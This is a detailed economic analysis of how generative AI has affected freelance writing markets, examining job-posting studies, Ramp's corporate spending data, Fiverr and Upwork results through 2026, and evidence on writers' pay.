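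Comparing the two studies gives the best evidence that AI did not drive the growth in the comparison group. Over nearly the same months, that group grew 17 percent on one platform and shrank 12 percent on the other, yet exposed work fell by similar amounts relative to it, 24 and 21 percent. This would be a strange coincidence if AI had caused the changes in the comparison groups, but it would be expected if each platform had its own good or bad year. Complementary work also rose by about 12 percent on the growing platform. The evidence is only suggestive because the two comparison groups contain different kinds of work.

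AI can also reduce postings in the comparison group, which hides part of the loss. Data entry makes up a third of Demirci and colleagues' comparison group, and language models can do some of it. Data entry postings fell by about 21 percent, against 7 percent for audio and video services. Without data entry in the comparison, the relative fall in writing would be about 34 percent instead of 30. Teutloff and colleagues had a similar problem with graphic design, which they had classed as unaffected because they considered only text models. Removing the graphic design clusters barely changed their result.

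A poor comparison group badly distorted the estimate in the Freelancer.com study. Zhu and colleagues compared AI-related postings with all others and concluded that ChatGPT's release had raised AI-related postings by about 750 a day. Those postings actually rose from 15 a day to 29. Almost all of the estimated effect comes from the other postings, which fell by more than 700 a day. When raw counts are compared, a fall in a very large group looks like a gain for a very small one. Both posting studies avoid this error by comparing percentage changes.

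### Budgets and the composition effect

Demirci and colleagues found that, among employers who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT, the maximum budget for automation-prone jobs rose 5.7 percent relative to manual-intensive ones, although weaker demand for human writing might be expected to lower it. The number of bids per job rose 8.6 percent.

Higher average budgets don't require anyone to offer more for the same work. Suppose clients post 60 product descriptions with a budget of $50 each and 40 technical guides with a budget of $200 each. The average budget is $110. Then ChatGPT takes over half of the descriptions:

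| | Descriptions at $50 | Guides at $200 | Average budget | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 40 | $110 | $11,000 |
| After | 30 | 40 | $136 | $9,500 |

The total falls 14 percent, but the average rises 23 percent even though no budget has changed, because the cheapest items have left the sample. Economists call this a composition effect. Rising average pay in a shrinking occupation can therefore be a sign of substitution.

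Demirci and colleagues compared each employer with itself, so the average could not have risen merely because clients with small budgets had left. But the same client can stop posting product descriptions and keep posting technical guides. The remaining jobs required slightly more skills on average, 0.5 percent more in the working paper and 2.2 percent more in the later figures that The Decoder reports. A change in the mix of jobs probably explains at least part of the 5.7 percent rise.

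Teutloff and colleagues estimate that budgets for substitutable jobs fell about 12 percent relative to unaffected work, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. They report no significant change and conclude that clients would pay the same price but wanted less work. But the jobs that disappeared were the shortest, which should have had the smallest budgets, so their loss should have raised the average. Clients may have been offering less for comparable work. Neither study records what freelancers were finally paid.

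The same caution applies to a figure from Upwork. According to Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), Upwork calculated that freelancers whose work is at least a quarter coding were earning 11 percent more for the same jobs than when ChatGPT launched, while demand for repetitive coding had dipped. If "the same jobs" means the same category of job, losing the simplest tasks would raise average pay, and inflation may account for some of the rest.

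In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) found that clients bought bigger projects when the work was AI-related. Fixed-price budgets were 52 percent higher for AI-related jobs than for others in the same field and month. Hourly rates were only 1.5 percent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour for AI-related jobs worked 41 percent more hours in the first 90 days.

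### Why the Upwork estimate was only 2 percent

Postings for writing jobs fell by 20 to 30 percent in these studies, while Hui and colleagues found that writers on Upwork started 2 percent fewer jobs. Much of the gap comes from how Hui and colleagues handled months without work, since their alternative model estimates a drop of about 14 percent. Several other factors account for the rest, and each widens the gap.

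The Upwork figure is an average over freelancers who kept their profiles, so it can understate the loss of work when writers leave and the rest share the remaining jobs. If 100 writers have 100 jobs, and later 80 writers have 70, the market has lost 30 percent of its jobs but the average remaining writer has lost only 12.5 percent. A count of postings also reflects the work lost by writers who left.

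The two studies also used different comparison groups, and only Demirci and colleagues excluded programming from theirs. If half of a comparison group were programmers whose jobs had fallen 21 percent, the whole group would be down about 10 percent, and a 30 percent loss in writing would appear as 22 percent. Hui and colleagues also had only five months of data after the release, while Demirci and colleagues had eight.

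Many postings also never lead to paid work. On the platform Demirci and colleagues studied, clients awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. Some of the missing postings may have come from people who would never have hired anyone and who now try ChatGPT first. If so, paid work fell less than postings did. Still, a fall of a fifth to a third in the first eight months is a much better estimate of how much the writing market shrank than 2 percent.

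### Postings in 2025 and 2026

Both studies of job postings end in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's public release. Later counts come from companies and websites and have no comparison group, but they cover a much longer period.

Shibu cites Bloomberry figures showing that Upwork job posts for writing fell 33 percent from November 2022 to February 2024, while translation fell 19 percent and customer service 16 percent. Most other categories grew. For 2025, Mediabistro cites the Vollna Upwork Market Report, which analyzed 2.2 million projects and found writing down 32 percent in a year, the largest fall of any category. If writing posts held their February 2024 level for the rest of that year, the 2025 fall left them at about 46 percent of their number before ChatGPT. The 2025 fall suggests that the decline was not a one-time shock, which would have leveled off by then.

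In 2025 writing no longer stood out as clearly, because eleven of Upwork's twelve main categories shrank. IT and networking fell 27 percent, translation 20 percent, and web and mobile development 13 percent, according to The Financial Express' *How artificial intelligence is dismantling the freelancer economy's lower rungs*. If writing were an early indicator, we would expect it to fall first and other fields to follow, but the same counts could also result from Upwork losing clients for reasons specific to the platform.

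Chin and colleagues avoid part of that problem by measuring each category's share of all Upwork postings, which doesn't change if every category declines at the same rate. Content writing's share fell from 1.84 percent in the first half of 2025 to 1.27 percent in the first half of 2026, a drop of about 31 percent in one year. Over the two years before that, content-writing posts had fallen more than twice as fast as Upwork postings overall. This kind of writing made up about 14 percent of the ChatGPT conversations they sampled, so people were using the chatbot for work that fewer of them were paying freelancers to do.

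Across 63 categories, the ones that people used ChatGPT for most tended to lose share on Upwork, and 43 categories fit that pattern. The authors describe the link as a correlation and do not claim that ChatGPT caused the changes. Within programming, web development's share of all postings fell by 2 percentage points in the latest year, while mobile development's rose by 2.3. Content writing has fallen in each of these counts since 2023.

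## Company spending on freelancers and on AI

Counts of job postings show that clients order less writing than they used to, but not whether the same clients now buy AI. Payment records can show both purchases by the same company. Stevens (2026), in *Payrolls to Prompts*, used records from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays invoices for businesses. He found that the companies most reliant on freelance marketplaces added about 3 cents of AI spending for each dollar they cut from the marketplaces. This is good evidence that companies left the marketplaces while they were buying AI, but weak evidence that 3 cents of AI can do a dollar's worth of freelance work.

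### Which companies and which payments

The records run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover thousands of firms, though Stevens gives no exact number. Stevens included only firms that spent at least $2,500 a month for two consecutive months in 2021 and paid a freelance marketplace in both the first and second quarters of 2022. For the statistical comparison, Stevens also dropped firms that spent less than $2,500 in the third quarter of 2025, because a firm that had closed would otherwise look like one that had stopped using freelancers.

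He counted spending on seven freelance marketplaces: Upwork, Fiverr, Toptal, PeoplePerHour, Arc, MarketerHire and Catalant. For AI he counted only OpenAI and Anthropic, because he could not separate AI spending from other spending at Google, Meta and Microsoft. He did not count content mills such as Textbroker, so the data don't show when a company stops buying bulk articles from one.

The marketplaces also sell design, programming and consulting, and a payment to Upwork doesn't show which service a company bought. Upwork's *AI Trends on the World's Work Marketplace* finds the substitution in the lowest-value writing and translation jobs, but Ramp's data can't be used to test this.

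### How far freelance spending fell

More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid nothing to one in the second quarter of 2025. About 80 percent spent between 0 and 5 percent of their money on the two AI companies. Moretti (2026), in *What the jobs report won't show*, reports Stevens's later figures, which extend the series by two quarters:

| Share of total spending | Q4 2021 | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 |
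|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance marketplaces | 0.66% | 0.14% | 0.10% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0% | 2.85% | 5.98% |

The share of a company's spending that goes to freelancers can fall without any freelancer losing work. If a company spends $1 million and $6,600 of it goes to freelancers, their share is 0.66 percent. If its total spending grows to $2 million and it pays freelancers the same amount, the share halves. Much of the early decline came from this kind of growth, because total spending on the marketplaces began to shrink only around the third quarter of 2024. That was more than a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, whereas postings for writing jobs fell within months. Writing is only part of what these companies buy from marketplaces, so spending on other work may have hidden an earlier drop in spending on writing.

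The number of firms that stopped using marketplaces is also hard to interpret, because companies often need a freelancer for only one project. Stevens selected firms that were all using marketplaces in early 2022, so the number of users among them could only go down. If a fifth of the remaining users left each year for ordinary reasons, about half would be gone after three years.

Moretti reports that 58.5 percent of the firms had stopped by the first quarter of 2026, eight points more than in the second quarter of 2025, and describes the shift to AI as accelerating. But a steady loss of about 21 percent of remaining users a year would produce both figures, 50.5 percent after three years and 58.5 percent after three and three-quarters. AI may have raised the rate to 21 percent, but Ramp's records begin too late to measure well how fast firms quit before ChatGPT.

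AI spending also grew far more than marketplace spending shrank. By the third quarter of 2025, the marketplaces had lost 0.52 points of share and the AI companies had gained 2.85. Even if all the money companies stopped spending on freelancers had gone to AI, it would account for less than a fifth of their AI spending, and by early 2026 less than a tenth. Companies have also moved money from traditional software to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets*.

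A few heavy spenders account for much of the total. The top 1 percent of US businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July 2026, more than 600 times what the typical company spent, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026). AI spending grew rapidly in early 2026, but growth has since slowed. Spending rose 1.65 percent in October, a pace at which it would double in about three and a half years, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

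### How Stevens computed the 3 cents

To connect the two changes, Stevens sorted firms into four groups by the share of their spending that went to marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022. He expected the heaviest users to adopt AI first, because they could spread the fixed cost of trying it over more work. He then estimated this model for every quarter:

share of spending = firm's usual level + change common to all firms + extra change for the firm's group

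He ran it once for the marketplaces' share and once for the AI companies' share. The extra change is a difference-in-differences estimate, with the first half of 2022 as the baseline and the firms that had relied on marketplaces least as the comparison group. The substitution ratio divides one extra change by the other:

AI spending added per $1 cut = extra rise in AI share ÷ extra fall in marketplace share

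Both shares are fractions of the same total, so the ratio can be read in dollars. In the third quarter of 2025, the extra rise in AI share for the heaviest users was 0.8 percentage points and the extra fall in marketplace share was 15 points. That gives 0.8 ÷ 15, or about 5 cents, not 3. The published numbers disagree with one another:

| Basis | AI spending per $1 cut | Implied cost advantage |
|---|---|---|
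| The two reported changes, 0.8 and 15 points | $0.05 | 19 times |
| Stevens's headline ratio | $0.03 | 33 times |
| Stevens's stated saving | $0.04 to $0.05 | 20 to 25 times |

Rounding can't explain the gap, because the unrounded changes would still give a ratio of at least 4.8 cents. To get 3 cents, the rise in AI share would have to be about 0.45 points, or the fall in marketplace share about 27 points. Stevens also recalculated the ratio on 500 random redraws of the data to see how uncertain it was. The headline figure may be the middle of those 500 results, though he doesn't say so. That middle value need not equal the ratio of the two reported changes.

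The percentages that define the groups are also puzzling, and are more likely ranks than shares of spending. Stevens describes the top group as firms that put at least 75 percent of their spending into marketplaces, and the next group as firms that put in 50 to 75 percent. But the second group's share fell by only 2 points, and it would have fallen by at least 25 if half of these firms had quit, as half of the whole sample did. If the percentages are ranks, the top group is the quarter of firms with the highest shares.

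### Why the next group gives 30 cents

For the second group, Stevens estimates that companies spent 30 cents on AI for each dollar they cut from freelance marketplaces. Their marketplace share fell 2 points, which implies that their AI share rose about 0.6 points. The two groups therefore raised their AI share by similar amounts, although one cut its freelance share seven times as much as the other.

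If AI replaced freelance work at a fixed rate, the group that cut freelance spending seven times as much should have bought about seven times as much AI. The AI spending looks more like a fixed purchase, such as subscriptions that cost the same whether employees use them to replace one freelancer or ten. Stevens mentions economies of scale as a possible explanation but does not test it.

The ratio is also unstable because its denominator is small, as the newsletter Engineer's Codex points out. With the same rise in AI spending, the result would be 20 cents if the second group's share had fallen by 3 points instead of 2, and 60 cents if it had fallen by 1 point.

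Stevens writes that the true figure probably lies between 3 and 30 cents, but there may be no single true rate, and if there is one, it may fall outside that range. The estimate for the top group is statistically significant in every quarter, while the estimate for the second group is significant only in the last. Both estimates leave out the same costs, so both could be too low. Both also include AI that firms bought for other purposes, which pushes them up.

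### Whether AI caused the shift

The heaviest users' marketplace share of spending had begun to fall before ChatGPT's release. It was significantly higher in the last quarter of 2021 than in the first half of 2022. Stevens acknowledges this but argues that the later drop was much larger and persisted.

Grouping firms by the share of their spending that went to freelancers could produce a large and lasting drop in the top group even if AI had no effect. Suppose a new company spends $10,000 in a quarter, including $8,000 on a freelancer who builds its website. That puts it in the top group. Two years later it spends $40,000 a quarter and still pays freelancers $8,000, so its share has fallen from 80 percent to 20 percent although it buys as much freelance work as before. Firms that started with almost no freelance spending can't fall as far. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Sorting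 firms by their share in an earlier year, and tracking them up to ChatGPT's release, would show how much of the drop is normal.

The rise in AI spending among the same firms is better evidence, because regression to the mean wouldn't produce it. Stevens found that firms that had relied more on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT later spent a larger share of their budgets on AI, and that the heaviest marketplace users adopted AI earliest. But the type of company could explain part of this link. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, 2026) matched Ramp's payments to workforce records and found that the heaviest AI spenders averaged 27 employees, compared with 104 at firms that never adopted AI. Nearly two thirds of these heavy spenders were in information, finance or professional services. Small technical companies plausibly use Upwork more than others, and would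 have tried AI early even if they had never hired a freelancer.

Also, some companies that leave a marketplace may still use freelancers. A company that moved its writer from Upwork to a direct contract would appear in Stevens's data as having stopped. One reader who replied to Ramp's letter about the study objected that marketplaces are the bottom of the freelance market. The reader's impression was that most companies they knew had hired more contractors over the previous two years, usually in ongoing relationships.

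### The costs that payments leave out

The study misses some AI spending because it leaves out some vendors. A company that replaced an illustrator with Midjourney, or a copywriter with Google's Gemini, would appear to spend less on freelancers and no more on AI. Kharazian and colleagues later counted a much wider range of vendors, including image generators and coding agents, but did not recalculate the ratio.

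The ratio also depends heavily on how much AI spending is counted. It uses only the rise in AI share beyond that of the least reliant firms. If those firms gave AI 2.85 percent of their budgets, the figure for the whole sample, the heaviest users gave it about 3.65 percent. Attributing all of that spending to the freelance cut would give 24 cents per dollar instead of 5, though this overestimates the subscription cost because employees use AI for much else.

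Staff time is the larger omission from the spending figures. In *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (2026), Kharazian and Stevens found that companies' AI use drops at weekends, just as their card spending does. Sunday's share of weekly use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. They conclude that employees start and supervise most AI use. Some automated systems would also be used less on Sundays, because customers send fewer questions then, but a business that replaces a copywriter with ChatGPT still needs someone to write the prompts and check the text.

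Suppose a company used to pay a freelancer $1,000 for 20 product descriptions. It now pays $30 for AI, and an employee who costs $40 an hour spends 15 minutes on each description. The AI bill is 3 cents for each dollar the company used to pay the freelancer. The employee's time adds $200, which raises the cost to 23 cents, still far less than the freelancer charged. Stevens notes that he cannot see the cost of engineers or infrastructure for AI built in-house.

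The payments also don't measure output. Engineer's Codex notes that the ratio doesn't link canceled contracts to particular AI bills, so one team may have automated its assignments while another dropped them. It recommends comparing the cost of each piece of work a company accepts, including review and corrections. In Ramp's data, a company that stops publishing a blog because search traffic has collapsed, and buys ChatGPT for its accountants, looks the same as one that has replaced its blog writers with AI.

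### Jobs at the companies that bought AI

Companies could be hiring people to run AI systems faster than they drop freelancers, as Stevens notes. Kharazian and colleagues measured employment directly in 21,559 US firms, comparing firms that had begun paying regularly for AI with firms that would do so later. Headcount at the third of adopters that spent most per employee rose about 10 percent relative to the comparison group over the two years after adoption, and entry-level headcount rose 12 percent. Headcount at the other adopters did not change detectably.

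AI may not have caused the job gains at the companies that spent heavily on it. A company that expects to grow may both buy AI and hire people, and the heavy spenders already differed from their comparison group in 3 of the 11 months tested before adoption. Only the information sector, which includes software and media companies, had statistically clear gains.

The findings on freelancers and on employees can both be true of the same company. In Ramp's *Companies hire more after AI adoption*, Kharazian suggests that AI helps small firms grow by letting them take on work that used to require a new hire. A growing company might drop its Upwork writers and hire a marketing employee who drafts with AI. Marketing headcount did rise about 6 percent among the heavy spenders, though that estimate is only marginally significant and is for one of the outcomes with weaker checks. The comparison leaves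 out freelancers because the workforce records count a company's employees but not the people it hires through a marketplace.

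## Fiverr and Upwork accounts through 2026

Ramp's payment records cover only a few thousand companies, but the marketplaces' own accounts, which cover every client, also show buyers leaving. Fiverr, whose freelancers sell mostly small, fixed-price services such as logos and product descriptions, had 2.4 million buyers in September 2026, 26 percent fewer than a year earlier. Upwork has lost clients more slowly. Average spending per customer has risen at both companies, which managers present as a move toward complex work. At Fiverr, most or all of that rise could come from small buyers leaving.

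### The figures since 2021

Both companies grew quickly during the pandemic. Fiverr's revenue rose from about $300 million in 2021 to about $360 million in 2023, but its number of buyers stopped growing in 2022 at a little over 4 million. Upwork's revenue rose from about $500 million to about $690 million over the same years. Its gross services volume (GSV), the total that clients spend through the marketplace, leveled off at about $4.1 billion in 2022 and 2023.

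Later figures show customers leaving both companies:

| Date | Fiverr buyers | Annual spending per buyer | Upwork clients | Annual GSV per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 3.4 million | $318 | 796,000 | about $4,980 |
| September 2025 | 3.3 million | $330 | 794,000 | about $5,020 |
| June 2026 | 2.7 million | $368 | 763,000 | $5,230 |
| September 2026 | 2.4 million | $373 | about 715,000 | $5,418 |

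Fiverr (2026) counts as a buyer anyone who placed an order in the previous 12 months, even if the order was later canceled. A person who stops ordering therefore stays in the count for up to a year, and the total reacts slowly to a sudden drop in demand. Quarterly sales react faster. Marketplace revenue below is what Fiverr keeps from freelance orders, about 28 percent of what buyers spend:

| Quarter | Fiverr marketplace revenue | Change on a year earlier | Upwork GSV | Change on a year earlier |
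|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $67.1 million | −14% | $986 million | 0% |
| Q2 2026 | $63.1 million | −15.5% | $966 million | −4% |
| Q3 2026 | $55.4 million | −25% | $914 million | about −10% |

Two of the Upwork figures for the third quarter of 2026 are estimates. In its second-quarter results, Upwork (2026) reported 763,000 clients and spending of $5,230 per client, or $3.99 billion over 12 months. Subtracting the $1.95 billion spent in the first half of 2026 leaves $2.04 billion for the second half of 2025, an average of about $1.02 billion a quarter. Spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 10 percent below that average. Replacing the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026 in the 12-month total, then dividing by $5,418 per client, gives about 715,000 clients.

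### Fiverr's revenue and its marketplace

Fiverr's total revenue rose 10 percent in 2025, from $391.5 million to $430.9 million, while its marketplace revenue fell from $303.1 million to $297.5 million, according to the company's results for that year. Buyers were spending less on freelancers, and the growth came from what Fiverr calls services, which include subscriptions, advertising by freelancers, and AutoDS, a software tool for online shops.

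In September 2025 Fiverr laid off about a third of its staff, which does not include the freelancers who sell through it. Globes reported the layoffs and a later cut in the company's forecast in *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026). Costs fell faster than revenue, and net income rose from $4.0 million in the first half of 2025 to $13.0 million in the first half of 2026. As at Demand Media in 2011, the company's finances improved for a time while the people who did the work were losing orders.

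On July 29, 2026, Fiverr cut its annual revenue forecast from $380–420 million to $356–372 million. Chief executive Micha Kaufman said that AI absorbs "high-volume, low-value, transactional tasks" while creating a need for longer projects. In Fiverr's *Q2 2026 Shareholder Letter*, management added that cheap work was shrinking faster than expensive work was growing and still made up most of the business.

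Edgeman (2026) reported in *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* that Fiverr's third-quarter revenue was $90.9 million, above its forecast of $80–88 million. But marketplace revenue fell by a quarter, while services revenue rose 3 percent, helped by an e-commerce campaign at AutoDS. Over the 12 months to September, buyers spent about $910 million on the marketplace, 16 percent less than in the previous 12 months.

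### What AI work adds at Upwork

Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, said in November 2025 that the company was on a path to "sustained, multi-year growth", TipRanks reported. Gross services volume was flat in the first quarter of 2026 and has fallen since. In August 2026 the company forecast annual revenue of $730–750 million, implying that revenue in the second half would be 6 to 11 percent lower than in the first.

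Spending on freelancers with AI skills reached $112 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent from about $72 million a year earlier, according to the remarks that Upwork (2026) prepared for its earnings call. That was about 12 percent of gross services volume. Spending on all other freelancers fell about 15 percent, from roughly $950 million to $800 million, so the $40 million gain offset a little over a quarter of the decline.

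Even the $40 million may overstate the new demand. The figure counts money paid to "AI-skilled talent", and a web developer who adds AI to a list of skills could move existing work into that category. One quarter earlier, Upwork had reported growth of 22 percent in "AI-related work". The two measures may not cover the same jobs, so the rise from 22 to 55 percent doesn't establish that growth sped up.

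### How far departures explain the higher spending

Fiverr's spending per buyer rose by $50 in the year to June 2026, from $318 to $368. Over the same period the number of buyers fell from 3,425,000 to 2,676,000, a net loss of 749,000. To see how much of the rise the composition effect could explain, suppose that the remaining buyers spent exactly what they had spent before:

new average = (old total spending − spending of departed buyers) ÷ remaining buyers

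Total spending was about $1,089 million before and $985 million after. Fiverr doesn't publish what the departed buyers used to spend, so the table tries several values:

| Average yearly spending of departed buyers | New average if nobody else changed | What remaining buyers must have done to reach $368 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $393 | Cut spending by 6% |
| $100 | $379 | Cut spending by 3% |
| $139 | $368 | Kept spending the same |
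| $200 | $351 | Raised spending by 5% |
| $318 (the old average) | $318 | Raised spending by 16% |

If the buyers who left had each spent $139 a year, their leaving would explain the whole rise. That is one or two small orders, which is plausible for customers who wanted cheap, quick work.

Fiverr's large projects grew, so the remaining buyers probably contributed something to the rise in spending per buyer. Projects of $1,000 or more made up 15 percent of spending on completed orders in the year to June, or about $148 million. Spending on such projects had grown 22.8 percent in 2025. If that rate held, they added about $27 million over the year to June, or $10 per remaining buyer. Departures would account for the other $40, about four fifths of the rise, if the buyers who left had spent about $175 a year each.

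The third-quarter figures are weaker evidence that the remaining buyers spent more. Total spending fell 16 percent and the number of buyers fell 26 percent. If the buyers who left had been spending $207 a year, nearly two thirds of the old average, their departure would explain the whole rise in average spending. Fiverr also reported that large projects grew from 15 to 16 percent of order value within one quarter, which happened because spending on smaller projects fell. Spending on large projects was about $146 million (16 percent of $910 million), roughly the same as in June.

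A drop in new customers also raises average spending per buyer, even if no one leaves. A buyer who joins in April and spends $20 a month has spent $60 by the end of June, while one who joined years ago and spends at the same rate has spent $240 over the past 12 months. When fewer buyers join, fewer of these part-year totals pull down the average.

Until the middle of 2026, the increase in spending per client at Upwork did not come only from low-spending clients leaving. Clients spent about as much in the 12 months to June as in the year before, although there were 33,000 fewer of them. Even if those who left had spent nothing, their departure would have raised the average by only 4.3 percent, and Upwork reported a 5 percent increase. By September the increase was 8 percent, but total spending had begun to fall. Departures could then explain the whole increase in the average if the clients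 who left had each spent around $1,300 a year, a quarter of the average.

Upwork's average contract was also 9 percent larger in the third quarter than a year earlier. If GSV fell 10 percent, the number of contracts fell about 18 percent. Work worth $100,000 or more grew, but many freelancers who depended on small contracts must have found fewer of them.

### What the companies say about writing and translation

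Neither Fiverr nor Upwork reported spending on writing or translation in its 2026 results. Fiverr named its growing categories, programming and graphic design, but described the shrinking ones only as low-value or susceptible to automation. Upwork also referred only to "lower-complexity work". The only report that Fiverr's chief executive named writing and translation is secondhand, from a Chinese news summary, CFi.CN's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026). Upwork's own research on AI, published separately from its results, found AI substituting for freelancers in the cheapest writing and translation jobs.

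Cheap writing is too small a part of Upwork to explain the company's decline. Content writing makes up little more than 1 percent of its job postings, so even if every posting lost in the past year had led to paid work, the loss would account for less than one percentage point of the drop in GSV. Most of the 2026 drop must have come from other kinds of work. Fiverr sells more small jobs, so writing could matter more there, but its accounts don't show how much.

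The accounts are therefore a poor measure of what happened to writers, but a better guide to when cheap freelance work in general began to shrink quickly. The rapid decline was already under way at Fiverr in 2025 and began at Upwork in 2026, more than three years after postings for writing jobs started to fall.

### Causes other than AI doing the work

The end of the pandemic boom explains why growth stopped better than it explains the recent losses, which have accelerated. Fiverr had 12 percent fewer buyers in September 2025 than a year earlier, and the year-on-year decline grew to 14 percent in December, 22 percent in June 2026 and 26 percent in September 2026. If buyers had only been returning to their pre-pandemic habits, the decline should have been steepest in 2022 and 2023 and then faded.

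A weak economy could produce the same pattern as AI, because small firms cut back on occasional projects first. Fiverr's managers said in 2025 that small and midsize businesses were cautious about spending (Lee, 2025, *5 Revealing Analyst Questions From Fiverr's Q2 Earnings Call*). Upwork still described the environment as "challenging" in August 2026. The accounts can't separate the two effects, since both would remove the smallest customers.

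Average fees rose only slightly. Fiverr's share of each order went from 27.6 percent in the year to June 2025 to 28.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, an extra 60 cents on a $100 order. Upwork's revenue per $100 of GSV rose from about $19.40 to $20.40 over the same period, partly because more clients now use its more expensive Business Plus plan. This is one reason its revenue fell less than its GSV. Increases this small are unlikely to have driven away a quarter of Fiverr's buyers, although the averages could hide a larger increase on small orders.

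The companies' own decisions had a larger effect. In February 2026 Fiverr told investors that its plan "intentionally deprioritizes incremental optimization of low-end transactions". In the second quarter it spent 7 percent less on sales and marketing than a year earlier, and 22 percent less on research and development. Advertising less and no longer improving the service for small buyers would be expected to reduce their number. But Fiverr had already made this plan when it forecast $380–420 million, so the plan doesn't explain why the company had to cut the forecast five months later.

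Upwork is also steering clients toward larger contracts. Gross services volume on its Business Plus plan rose 132 percent in a year, to 8 percent of Upwork's total. About 40 percent of the plan's active clients were new to Upwork, so much of the growth could be spending that existing clients moved to the plan.

The loss of visitors from search engines is the strongest alternative explanation to AI directly replacing freelancers. Many customers find a freelancer by searching the web, so the marketplaces depend on Google much as eHow did. In October 2026 Fiverr's finance chief, Esti Levy-Dadon, blamed the loss of buyers on both a decline in cheap work and changes in search. She also said disruption to search had slowed growth in large programming and design projects. A drop in visitors would slow demand for $1,000 software projects, which AI writing cheap product descriptions would not do.

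Changes in search also help explain why both marketplaces worsened in the same quarter, since that timing fits a shared shock better than a decision by one company. In its July letter, Fiverr described a drop in demand and traffic that had begun in the previous few weeks, and partly blamed updates to language models. Upwork's managers likewise told investors that people were turning from search engines to AI assistants.

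AI assistants also bring Fiverr some new customers. Its sales to first-time buyers who came through AI tools rose about 64 percent in one quarter, but the company didn't disclose the amount of those sales, and its marketplace revenue still fell.

Counts of new and returning buyers would help to separate the two causes. If customers were replacing freelancers with AI, existing buyers should order less. If they were no longer finding the site, the number of first-time buyers should fall most. Neither company published this split in its third-quarter results. Some cases involve both causes. A shop owner who once searched for a product-description writer, and now asks ChatGPT to write the text, no longer visits the site or places an order.

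### What managers gain from each explanation

Kaufman's explanation of the marketplace's weakness changed twice in 15 months. In the summer of 2025 he pointed to economic uncertainty when discussing its weak revenue, according to PYMNTS's *Fiverr Revenue Climbs 15% on ‘Surging Demand’ for AI Expertise*. TipRanks' *Fiverr reports Q2 EPS 69c, consensus 67c* quotes him that summer calling AI "a power driver for everything we do". In July 2026 he blamed rapid AI adoption. In October he said of the business, "It is not a talent problem. It is a funnel problem". By then the number of buyers had been falling for well over two years.

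Blaming AI shifts responsibility from managers to an industry-wide force, and it can make layoffs look like modernization. After the cuts of September 2025, Kaufman said the restructuring would help Fiverr establish an "AI-first mentality". But blaming AI for lost demand hurts a company whose investors already fear that AI will replace it. Fiverr's shares had lost 41 percent of their value in 2026 before the July results, and fell about another 17 percent in early trading on the day they were released. Managers had little reason to invent that explanation, so it deserves more weight than the optimism of 2025.

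The October explanation is more convenient for a company, which can rebuild a sales channel but can't stop customers from using ChatGPT. It may still be right, since Upwork's managers reported the same disruption.

Stressing complex work also has a drawback, though a smaller one. It draws attention to spending per buyer, which rises when small customers leave, and away from total spending, which falls. Upwork has reported nine straight quarters of growth in GSV per client, but in the ninth, total GSV had its steepest fall of the year. The promised benefits are also some way off. In February 2026 Fiverr expected measurable progress within four to six quarters, and by July it expected the full financial effect to take at least six.

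## Pay and tasks of copywriters and content-mill writers

Fiverr and Upwork don't publish what writers earn, so evidence on pay per word comes from rate cards, surveys and writers' own accounts. This evidence is thin, and none of it tracks the price of the same kind of article from 2022 to 2026. The rates that content mills and established copywriters quote have risen slightly, but many writers have lost work or now earn less per article for correcting AI drafts.

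### Rate cards and closures

Textbroker paid three-star writers 1.0 cent a word in 2016 and now pays them 1.1 cents, and its five-star rate has gone from 5.0 to 5.5 cents, according to Best Writing's *Get Paid to Write Articles*. Both rates rose by 10 percent, so Textbroker probably raised all its rates at once. US consumer prices rose by more than a third over the decade, mostly before ChatGPT's release, so a three-star writer's pay per word now buys about a fifth less.

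Textbroker's rates are a poor guide to demand because it sets one price for each star level. When clients order fewer articles, writers find fewer orders at the same rate. The number of orders would be a better measure. In a job advertisement on ProBlogger, Textbroker said it had an average of 3,500 open orders, plus 6,000 for teams of writers attached to a particular client or topic, but a single count can't show a trend. A reviewer at Website Planet who searched for four-star writers found only 200. Many had never submitted an order or had been inactive for ten years, which is too long for ChatGPT to be the cause.

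Semrush, which sells SEO software, announced the end of its Content Marketplace without giving an exact reason, according to The White Label Agency. Scripted reports that ClearVoice, an article marketplace that Fiverr bought in 2019, also plans to shut down. Both reports come from companies that want the marketplaces' clients. Closures also distort the price record, because the remaining rate cards come only from marketplaces still in business.

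*Is Content Writing a Dying Service?* (2026), from the vendor Stellar Content, reports that businesses that once paid $200 to $400 or more per page now ask why they should pay anything close to that. This is evidence of how clients bargain, but it doesn't show what they end up paying.

### Why surveys of writers show no clear trend

Survey estimates of writers' pay differ by more than rates could plausibly have changed. In January 2026, 500 freelance writers reported an average of 42 cents a word, according to Best Writing. A survey by the American Writers and Artists Institute put the professional copywriting rate at about 70 cents in the same year. Both figures are dozens of times what Textbroker pays a three-star writer, so most people who answer these surveys do not work for content mills.

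Per-word rates also matter less now that 53 percent of writers charge by the project. A writer who charges $300 for an article and uses AI to finish it in half the time earns the same per word as before but twice as much per hour.

Income figures are also uncertain. Best Writing's *47 Freelance Writing Statistics for 2026* reports that 19.4 percent of freelance writers earn more than $5,000 a month, but the same site's page of rate statistics reports that 65.9 percent earn that amount or less, which would leave 34 percent earning more.

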